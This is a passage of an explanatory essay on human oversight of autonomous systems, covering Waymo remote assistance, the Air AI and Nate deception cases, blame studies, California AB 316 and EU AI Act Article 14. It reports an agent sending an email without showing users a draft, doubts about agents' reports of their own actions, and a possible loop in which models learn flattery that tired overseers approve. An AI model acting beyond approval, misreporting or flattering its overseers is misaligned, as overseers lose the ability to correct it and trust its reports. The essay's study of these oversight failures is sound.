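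About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. One assistant for every 43 vehicles is far too few people to drive the fleet remotely, but the ratio doesn't show how often the cars get help. With 70 assistants always on duty, Waymo has about 106 seconds of staff time for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. If a typical request took ten seconds, the assistants could handle ten requests per ride.

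*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says it isn't material to how well the cars perform. But the figure does help show how autonomous they are, since a car that needs an answer once a month is more autonomous than one that needs an answer every mile, even though both can be Level 4.

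Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. Koopman's test is whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. That is the right test, though calling the staff drivers obscures whether the car or a person brakes for a cyclist. Waymo's crash figures are relevant to the test because they include the effect of any remote help. The company reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it can't show how safe the cars would be without remote help.

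### When the assistant is wrong, or the car doesn't ask

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

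Markey's office rightly says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but here it had requested a fact, presumably because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information because of the delay. Neither seems likely, since the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

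Remote assistance can also fail because the car doesn't recognise a problem and so doesn't request help. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says that the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and made more remote assistance available for cars that had already entered such a zone.

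The problem returned in November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 and, the next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November. The company paused its freeway rides in other states too, but rides on ordinary streets continued. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports another recall that month, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand.

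### What applies to software agents

Product names probably influence how closely people watch software too, though Teoh's percentages apply only to cars. SAE's method of defining levels by who must watch and who must take over is also useful for software. But a driver's duty at Level 2 stays the same for the whole trip, while a coding agent may edit a file without asking and then wait for approval to delete a database. The agent's seller would therefore have to say who checks each kind of action.

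The school bus incident shows the risk of treating a person's answer as the final safeguard. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers likewise approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Designers could require more confirmation for the riskier answer. A wrong "Yes" from the Waymo assistant would have made the car wait a little longer, whereas the wrong "No" put children at risk. The car could have asked a second assistant before accepting the "No". Similarly, an agent could keep old files after a single reply but require a second confirmation to delete them.

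Most software agents have an advantage over cars because they can wait for a person's approval. A driver may have only a second or two to correct the steering, so asking permission for every turn of the wheel would be impractical, but an agent can usually put off a deletion until morning without harming anyone. Cars are better at checking that their supervisors are paying attention. They can detect hands on the wheel or track the driver's gaze, while an ordinary permission prompt registers only a click. ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode came closer to the cars' attention checks by pausing when the user became inactive.

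Waymo also has more control over its cars than many software companies have over their agents. It owns every vehicle in the July recall. It kept them off freeways while it worked on the fault and updated them all within two weeks. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers could withdraw a faulty tool just as quickly, but each OpenClaw user would have to install the fix or disconnect the inbox.

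## "Agentic" as a selling point: the Air AI case and what buyers understand

A regulator who objects to the name "Full Self-Driving" can compare it with SAE's levels of driving automation. "Agentic" has no agreed scale, so buyers and regulators have to work out what each seller means by it.

In 1974 the psychologist Stanley Milgram used the term "agentic state" for a condition in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, which is close to the opposite of autonomy. AI researchers later used "agentic" to describe a quality that systems can have to different degrees. In December 2023 researchers at OpenAI described a system as more agentic the better it could pursue complex goals in complex settings with little direct supervision. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who promoted "agentic workflows" in the spring of 2024, liked the adjective because people could use it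 without arguing about whether a program was truly an agent.

The same looseness suited marketing. Researchers could call a system slightly agentic, but advertisements rarely specify the degree. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, announced its Agentforce product line in September 2024, and a month later Gartner put agentic AI at the top of its technology trends for 2025. According to Forrester's *As Consumers Turn To Agentic AI Use Cases, Businesses Must Adapt*, agentic AI had become one of the firm's top emerging technologies two years after its 2023 report on AI agents.

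### What Air AI sold

Air AI, an Arizona company, used autonomy as a selling point before the word "agentic" became popular. On 25 August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, sued the company, five related companies and their three owners. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) estimates that customers, many of them small businesses, had lost roughly $19 million since February 2023.

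Much of the advertising was for a program, sometimes called Odin, that held phone conversations. Air AI said it could talk for 10 to 40 minutes, sound like a real person and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". A marketing video said the AI "requires zero management", unlike an "average rep", who takes holidays, burns out and needs managers. None of the advertising quoted in the complaint uses "agentic". In call centres, "agent" is a job title for human workers, so calling software an "AI agent" there gives it an employee's title. The quoted advertising uses "agent" in the human sense, promising that the program could "do the entire job of a full time agent".

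The FTC alleged that some customers never received the phone software, and that for others it often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. One customer spent months preparing a test version for a building company but never showed it to the company. The building company needed software that could answer questions about a few floor plans and book follow-up meetings. The test version read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover.

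"Zero management" implies that the product has no control points, so nobody has to approve, watch or correct its work. According to the FTC, buyers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. That makes the product closer to a workflow, in Anthropic's sense, than to an agent. But unlike a workflow, which follows its script, the product improvised when it had no scripted answer.

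### Autonomy, earnings and refunds

Air AI sold the software in two packages. An "Access Card", which combined it with business coaching, typically cost $15,000 to $30,000. A licence to use and resell the software cost up to $100,000. The promises about what the software could do were only part of the case:

| Promise | What Air AI told buyers | What the FTC alleged | Charges that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
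| Autonomy | The AI replaces staff and needs no management | It often failed at basic tasks and needed extensive scripting | Count III |
| Earnings | Buyers would double or triple their money within months | Most made no money | Counts I, III and IV |
| Refunds | Buyers who fell short would get their money back | The company rarely paid | Counts II, III and IV |

Counts I and II rest on the general ban on deceptive practices. Count III, under the telemarketing rules, covers false statements about a product's performance and applies only to the Access Cards. The software was also the core of the reseller licences, but the FTC's charge about those licences, Count IV, concerns earnings claims, refunds and missing disclosure documents.

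Air AI's promises depended on one another. The company told licence buyers that they would earn a million dollars a month from a client using 12,000 AI representatives, but no client would use that many unless the software worked with little supervision. The refund guarantee made the other promises seem safe to believe. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company was completely out of cash, but it kept selling licences.

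The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read the case as a sign of FTC attention to AI agents and to tools that promise to reduce headcount. *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case*, a note from the law firm Perkins Coie, counts it as the third case under the Trump administration about unfounded claims for AI. Those readings fit the facts alleged in the complaint better than the charges, most of which would stand even if Air AI's product had not involved AI.

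The parties settled in March 2026, as MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reported on the 24th. The FTC announced a proposed $18 million judgment, largely suspended because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They have to pay $50,000 towards consumer relief, about a quarter of a cent for each dollar customers allegedly lost. The proposed order, which needed a judge's approval, also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services.

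The case settled, so no court decided whether "zero management" was deceptive, or how much supervision a product can need before calling it "autonomous" is false.

### Agent washing, and hidden workers

Selling ordinary software or a chatbot as an autonomous agent is known as agent washing. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". It said the others were relabelling assistants, chatbots and programs that repeat fixed clicks and keystrokes. Gartner's announcement didn't list the 130 or give a test that other analysts could apply. The percentage is also uncertain without an exact total, since 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 companies but 2.6% of 5,000.

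A test for whether a product is "agentic" would have been hard to write because definitions differ. A support chatbot that looks up an order, checks the returns policy and issues a refund meets Willison's definition of an agent, but it isn't "agentic AI" in the OECD's usual sense because it doesn't work with other agents. Although Gartner's estimate isn't a count, it is reasonable evidence that relabelling is common.

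The company behind the shopping app Nate did the reverse, secretly using people to do work it sold as automated. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that Nate's AI could complete purchases on shopping sites without human help. According to the indictment, the real rate of automation was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors, many in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

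A shopper might get the right shoes either way, but wouldn't know that a stranger had handled the order. Waymo at least discloses that its cars have remote staff. The workers' job was to complete purchases, and nothing in the indictment suggests that they checked whether a purchase was a good idea, so they don't count as a safeguard just because they were human.

### What people know about agents

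Forrester's *Don’t Leave Consumers Behind In Your Agentic AI Journey* reports that 12% of consumers in its online research community had heard of "agentic AI" and 38% of "AI agents". Most of those who knew either term took it to mean an AI assistant or customer service help. The article has no date, but it promotes a report from 2025, so both figures have probably risen since. Forrester doesn't give the number of respondents, and its community isn't a random sample of consumers. Members may well spend more time online than most people, in which case the figures for all consumers were lower at the time.

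Forrester warns readers not to confuse agentic AI with AI agents. Many sellers ignore this distinction, so a consumer who treats the terms as synonyms is using them as those sellers do.

People can still misunderstand an agent when they first use it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tested people who had never used one and found that they misunderstood when and why they had to take over. They worked out what the agent did from its results, because the interface gave them few clues in advance. Some participants thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole task. Others wrote very long requests to keep it from straying from the task.

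Professionals are more confident. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 73% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents reported taking. These answers are compatible, since someone who understands an agent well may know that its reports are unreliable. But respondents rated their own understanding, which people tend to overrate.

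### Regret after delegating

For Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue had connected to an inbox. They all knew chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. Each student gave it the same five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, then rated the result from 1 to 5:

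| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret what the agent did without their approval, even if it did it well. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

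Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people reduced the students' trust more than high stakes did, because the students were relaxed about the submission check even though it could affect a grade. But in that task the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting. If OpenClaw had submitted the assignment itself, the students might have objected just as strongly. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways.

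The evidence that students regretted a job done well is also weaker than it looks. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the unhappiness may have been about the email itself. The tasks always came in the same order, and asking people about risk after each one prompts them to name a risk. Still, the gap in the last column is very large, and it makes sense that students would want to read an email before it goes to a professor.

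Anthropic's August experiment showed that people can want a prompt without reading it. Pochampally and colleagues recommend that an agent ask before sending a message but search a folder without asking, which would also keep prompts rare.

### Does the word itself change anything?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the word "agentic" or "agent" in a product description. We can therefore only infer the word's effect on how closely people supervise a product, mainly from studies of car names, such as Teoh's, and from experiments on other words.

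In the most closely related experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), participants read seven or eight pages about AI. Some versions used human-like language, for example about how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no substantial difference to whom readers held responsible for harm or whether they feared losing control of AI. A separate group that read articles about catastrophic risks did change its views on AI's effect on society and on safety testing, so a single reading can shift opinions.

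The result is less firm for language models, the technology behind most agents. When Hou and colleagues analysed the texts about language models separately, the evidence was inconclusive on loss of control and on the responsibility of the user and of the AI. The experiment also measured opinions about AI in general, and an advertisement could leave those opinions unchanged but still lead someone to check a product less often if it is called "autonomous" rather than an "assistant".

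Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which people read descriptions of products such as smart televisions that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". Including the term made people less willing to buy. If "agentic" had a similar effect, it would put off some of the consumers it was meant to attract, though business buyers may react differently.

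An inexpensive experiment could directly test whether an agent's name affects how people check its work. Researchers could give people the same agent under the names "assistant", "agent" and "autonomous agent", plant a mistake in its work, and count how many people in each group opened the log and found the mistake.

### Whom people blame

The way a text describes an AI system's choices affects whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the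 AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

The scores depended on more than who made the choice. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame averaged 94. Another version described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user's blame then fell from 50 to 28 for the same innocent request. This comparison comes closest to testing a product description, but the longer text also gave the AI more to do, and the two groups took part in separate studies.

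A court can't make software pay damages, so it has to assign the fault to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, including one in which an AI deleted business data. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, this time among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

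Three participants started with the same split: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. The first moved the AI's share to the company. The second divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

If the company should take all of the AI's share of the blame, jurors gave some of it to the wrong party in 73% of the judgements that had faulted the AI. If a proportional split is fair, the figure is 27%. The 27% is better evidence that jurors changed their minds about the people involved, because the 73% also includes jurors who only scaled up their first answers. The 27% may still include some noise, because no comparison group answered the same question twice with the AI still on the list.

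### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a plumber's AI phone agent tells a caller who smells gas that it can wait until Monday. If the caller is injured and sues, neither the plumber nor the company that built the agent can use the defense that it came up with the advice on its own, even if the plumber bought it and the company sold it because it could work alone.

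The law doesn't make either of them automatically liable. The caller still has to prove the case, and the defendants can still argue that the advice didn't cause the injury, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The excuse was probably weak already, because US law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can bear fault. AB 316 mainly saves the injured person from arguing the point.

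It also allows the shift that Nguyen and colleagues measured. A company can't blame its agent, but it can say that the customer approved the action, and a permission prompt records the click whether or not the customer understood the command. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all the compensation they are due from any one party that deployed or used the AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim who can't collect from one of the parties, though a juror who assigns fault to the victim would still reduce the total.

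### What a useful description would state

"Autonomous AI phone agent" tells the plumber almost nothing about supervising the product. A useful description would cover at least four things:

| What the buyer needs to know | Example for the plumber's phone agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions it can take | It answers calls, reads the calendar, and books or cancels visits. It can't take payments or send emails. |
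| What it asks about by default | It books free slots without asking. It texts the owner before cancelling a visit, and passes any call about gas to a person. |
| How to stop it | A button in the app ends all its calls and sends new ones to voicemail, whether or not the agent responds. |
| What can be undone | The owner can cancel a booking. Nobody can take back what the agent has told a caller. |

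The Air AI case suggests that the description should also include how much preparation the product needs, since buyers allegedly spent their time writing the script. It needs a date too, because defaults change, as Claude Code's did in August 2026. The level on an autonomy certificate wouldn't replace the description, because it wouldn't show the plumber whether the agent can cancel visits.

A buyer can test each of the list's four lines. The plumber can't easily disprove "zero management", but can press the stop button during a trial call and find out whether the agent keeps talking. Sellers may object that such a list is dull and that buyers wouldn't read a long one, but four lines are shorter than most advertisements.

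## What the EU AI Act asks of a human overseer, and whether people can do it

In the European Union, how a seller describes an agent can also affect how much human oversight the law requires. California's AB 316 matters once someone sues over harm, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies to arrange oversight before they sell or use "high-risk" systems. Article 14 of the Act lists what the person overseeing such a system must be able to do.

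### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or its maker may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, policing, employment, and essential services. The listed uses include credit scoring and screening job applicants.

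The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on a system's intended purpose. The Commission, the EU's executive body, looks for that purpose in the maker's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The system's autonomy has almost no effect on the classification. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it ranks them and waits for a recruiter or rejects them on its own.

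A maker therefore can't avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system does a minor task, such as converting CVs to one file format. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the duties either. If one agent summarises CVs, another scores them and a third writes to applicants, the European Commission would assess all three as a single system.

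Most general-purpose agents fall under these duties only in some uses, because booking trains and editing code aren't on the list of high-risk uses. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The new use may be high-risk even though the software hasn't changed. An organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way can also take on the maker's legal duties, so a small firm that asks a general agent to rank CVs could become responsible for designing the oversight of software it didn't write.

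However, a maker can't avoid the high-risk rules just because its product is general-purpose. If it presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. Read literally, the guidelines could cover many agents that companies now sell as able to do any office job.

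### Guidance and dates

The guidelines aren't binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents aren't a separate legal category, that the existing definitions cover them, and that its views are "only preliminary".

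*EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the Act's definitions may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The wording seems broad enough, since it covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that emails applicants fits that description. The larger problem is that the Commission hasn't yet explained what good oversight of an agent looks like in practice.

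The duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. An amendment in 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has issued its own *Human Oversight Guideline*, but a company designing an oversight screen today has no EU standard to follow.

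### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager's job. Its AI agent reads the CVs, scores them, invites 20 people to interviews and emails rejections to the other 380. Under the Act, the company that made the agent is the "provider" and the logistics company is the "deployer".

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The left column below summarises what the overseer must be able to do, and the right column shows what that could mean for the hiring agent:

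| The overseer must be able to | In the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Known weaknesses, such as misreading foreign qualifications, and an alert if it suddenly rejects far more people than usual |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Training, and a screen that doesn't lead with the score |
| Interpret its output correctly | The reasons for each score, next to the relevant lines of the CV |
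| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to put an applicant back in the running before the rejection goes out |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A button that holds every unsent email |

Article 14 requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the article specifies what the overseer must be able to do, but not when they must do it. It also sets no minimum number of errors an overseer must catch.

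### What the deploying organisation owes

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer has to provide an overseer with competence, training, authority and support. A junior assistant who can see the agent's mistakes but isn't allowed to overrule it wouldn't qualify.

The logistics company also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It has to tell applicants that it is using the agent on them. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and notify the authorities and the provider or distributor.

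Besides the AI Act, providers of agents have obligations under other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

### Where the control point has to sit

A stop button alone wouldn't protect the applicants. The agent can send 380 emails in a minute, and an applicant who gets a rejection may accept another job that afternoon. An overseer can usefully override a rejection only if the agent holds it until someone has reviewed it.

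The design of that review matters as much as its position. If the screen shows only the 20 people the agent chose, the recruiter can remove a weak candidate but will never see a strong one the agent rejected. A single button marked "send 380 rejections" is just a permission prompt. But reading each rejected CV for two minutes would take almost 13 hours, and the company bought the agent to avoid that work.

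The draft guidelines describe a similar problem in background checks on applicants. A person formally reviews each case, but applicants the system flags as high risk may drop down the list, or off it, before anyone opens their file. The European Commission still classes such a system as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances.

People should also have control earlier, when someone sets the criteria. If the agent marks people down for gaps in employment, it may reject dozens of parents for the same reason, and correcting the rule once is easier than finding each of them later. Herrmann distinguishes several ways to intervene in individual decisions. The recruiter could reject the agent's ranking, change the result for one applicant, or alter a threshold for this vacancy and run the scoring again. Herrmann also suggests testing a changed threshold on old cases. The recruiter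 could apply it to last year's applications and see whether the agent would still have picked the people the company was glad it hired.

All of this requires a recruiter who can tell that a ranking is wrong.

### Why oversight is hard for people

Article 14 names one obstacle, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the agent gives an applicant 34 out of 100, a recruiter who would have been interested in the CV may look for reasons the score is right. The article requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. Knowing about a security problem didn't appear to make the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues more careful.

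In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem, the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is happening. Yet the operator still has to take over when the system fails, often in the hardest cases. A recruiter who has read thousands of CVs can probably spot a good candidate with an unusual career. After three years of approving an agent's shortlists, the same recruiter may be slower to spot one, and a new colleague may never have learned how.

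In a related criticism, Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies on government algorithms assume people can oversee the algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often can't. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and gives its makers someone else to blame. The logistics company might never have let an agent reject applicants alone, but might feel comfortable letting it reject them if a recruiter's name is on each batch.

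Article 14 is less exposed to this criticism than a rule that only requires a person in the loop, since it requires oversight to be effective and lists what makes that possible. But it still relies on a trained person with the right interface and enough authority noticing errors. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which shows that a provider shouldn't take an overseer's attention for granted. The result doesn't show that Article 14 will fail, because the testers weren't overseers under the Act and had no special training for the role.

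### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The user of an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's steps, judging whether each is safe and foreseeing its consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts. The user also gets less practice at the work the agent does, and so becomes worse at judging its later plans.

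Companies may then make this worse through training, even without intending to. Suppose a developer treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the next version of the agent produces more of them, and its users have even less reason to look closely.

The paper reviews existing research and makes an argument, but reports no new experiment. It has good evidence about lapses of attention and judgement. Studies have found that people mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Anthropic's experiment and the study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues fit this part of the argument.

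The evidence that supervising an agent erodes skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on lost skills and reduced critical thinking among people who use automated systems, along with developers' accounts of dull, distant supervision. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, which they call initial evidence. But writing an essay with a model differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can catch a mistake. A direct test would follow two groups of recruiters for a year, one reading CVs and the other approving an agent's rankings. Both groups would then look for known errors in the scores given to the same set of CVs.

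The training loop is even more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and support it with findings that users prefer and trust flattering models. These findings make the loop plausible but don't show that it has happened with agents.

A tired recruiter overseeing an AI system may do better after a lunch break, but one who has lost the skill, or never had it, won't.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise partway through a longer plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. An experienced recruiter, for example, might learn which kinds of CV the agent misreads and look for those.

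### Their remedies

The paper divides its remedies between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Applied to the logistics company, the main ones would look like this:

- **Deliberate friction.** The recruiter reads some CVs and records a decision before seeing the agent's scores. For a borderline applicant, the screen might ask what evidence would change the recruiter's mind.
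- **Better displays.** The agent groups similar rejections, such as everyone it turned down for lacking a forklift licence, so that the recruiter can judge the rule and its exceptions together.
- **Rotation and breaks.** Recruiters take turns at reviewing, and no one does it all day.
- **Practice.** Each recruiter regularly screens applications without the agent.

The organisation also has to give recruiters a reason to review rankings carefully. If it rewards them for filling jobs quickly, those who stop to question a ranking will lose out. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing speed targets and not assigning oversight to people who benefit when the system's output is accepted.

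Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. The company could add an invented application from a well-qualified person, give it a low score and check whether the overseer objects. This is probably the most useful item on the list for a company that wants to know whether its oversight works, because it measures the overseer's performance directly. Article 26 requires a competent overseer, and a planted error can show whether a competent person is still paying attention.

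These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and that measuring how long staff spend on each review is workplace surveillance. A recruiter who knows about the timer can also leave a CV open without reading it. Several of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. The approach assumes that people can remain good overseers if the work is arranged well. It also assumes that companies will give up some of the time the agent saves, which may be the harder condition to meet.

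### Asking people to approve less

The main alternative, often called graduated autonomy, is to use people's attention on fewer decisions. Whether an agent asks for approval depends on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. People watch other steps without approving them, review some in batches, or leave them to a second model. The company relaxes the approvals as the agent proves reliable. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, so the two approaches overlap. The main difference is whether the company concentrates on keeping its overseers sharp or on needing them less often.

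The logistics company might let the agent sort CVs and propose interview times from the start, but hold every rejection for a recruiter to review. After some months, it might let the agent reject applicants who lack a licence the job legally requires, while the recruiter keeps reviewing all other rejections. A second model could compare each rejection with the published criteria and pass doubtful ones to the recruiter.

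Article 14 would still apply if the company relaxed the approvals, because the agent's purpose would still be recruitment. The agent would also have more autonomy, and Article 14 requires oversight to match the level of autonomy. The company would therefore need to strengthen another part of its oversight, such as monitoring or the ability to reopen a decision.

Graduated autonomy assumes that someone can measure how reliable the agent is. If the measurement is based on people's approvals, it includes their mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 5% of applicants and the recruiter catches one in seven of those errors, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The company's records would then show an error rate of about 0.7%, and the company would give the agent more autonomy because the recruiter had missed most of its errors. Graduated autonomy also assumes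 that past results predict future ones, which they may not if the model, the kind of vacancy or the criteria change. If a second model does some of the checking, the company has to assume that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Hiring is an especially hard case because a company usually finds out when it hires the wrong person but rarely hears about a good applicant after turning them away. The agent could therefore build an excellent record while rejecting the same kind of qualified person every month.

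To find those errors, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the scores. If 19 of the 380 rejections were wrong, a sample of 40 would contain two of them on average and have about an 89% chance of containing at least one. A skilled reader could then tell the company that its agent needs attention. The other 17 applicants would benefit only if the company had not yet sent their rejections and read the remaining CVs.
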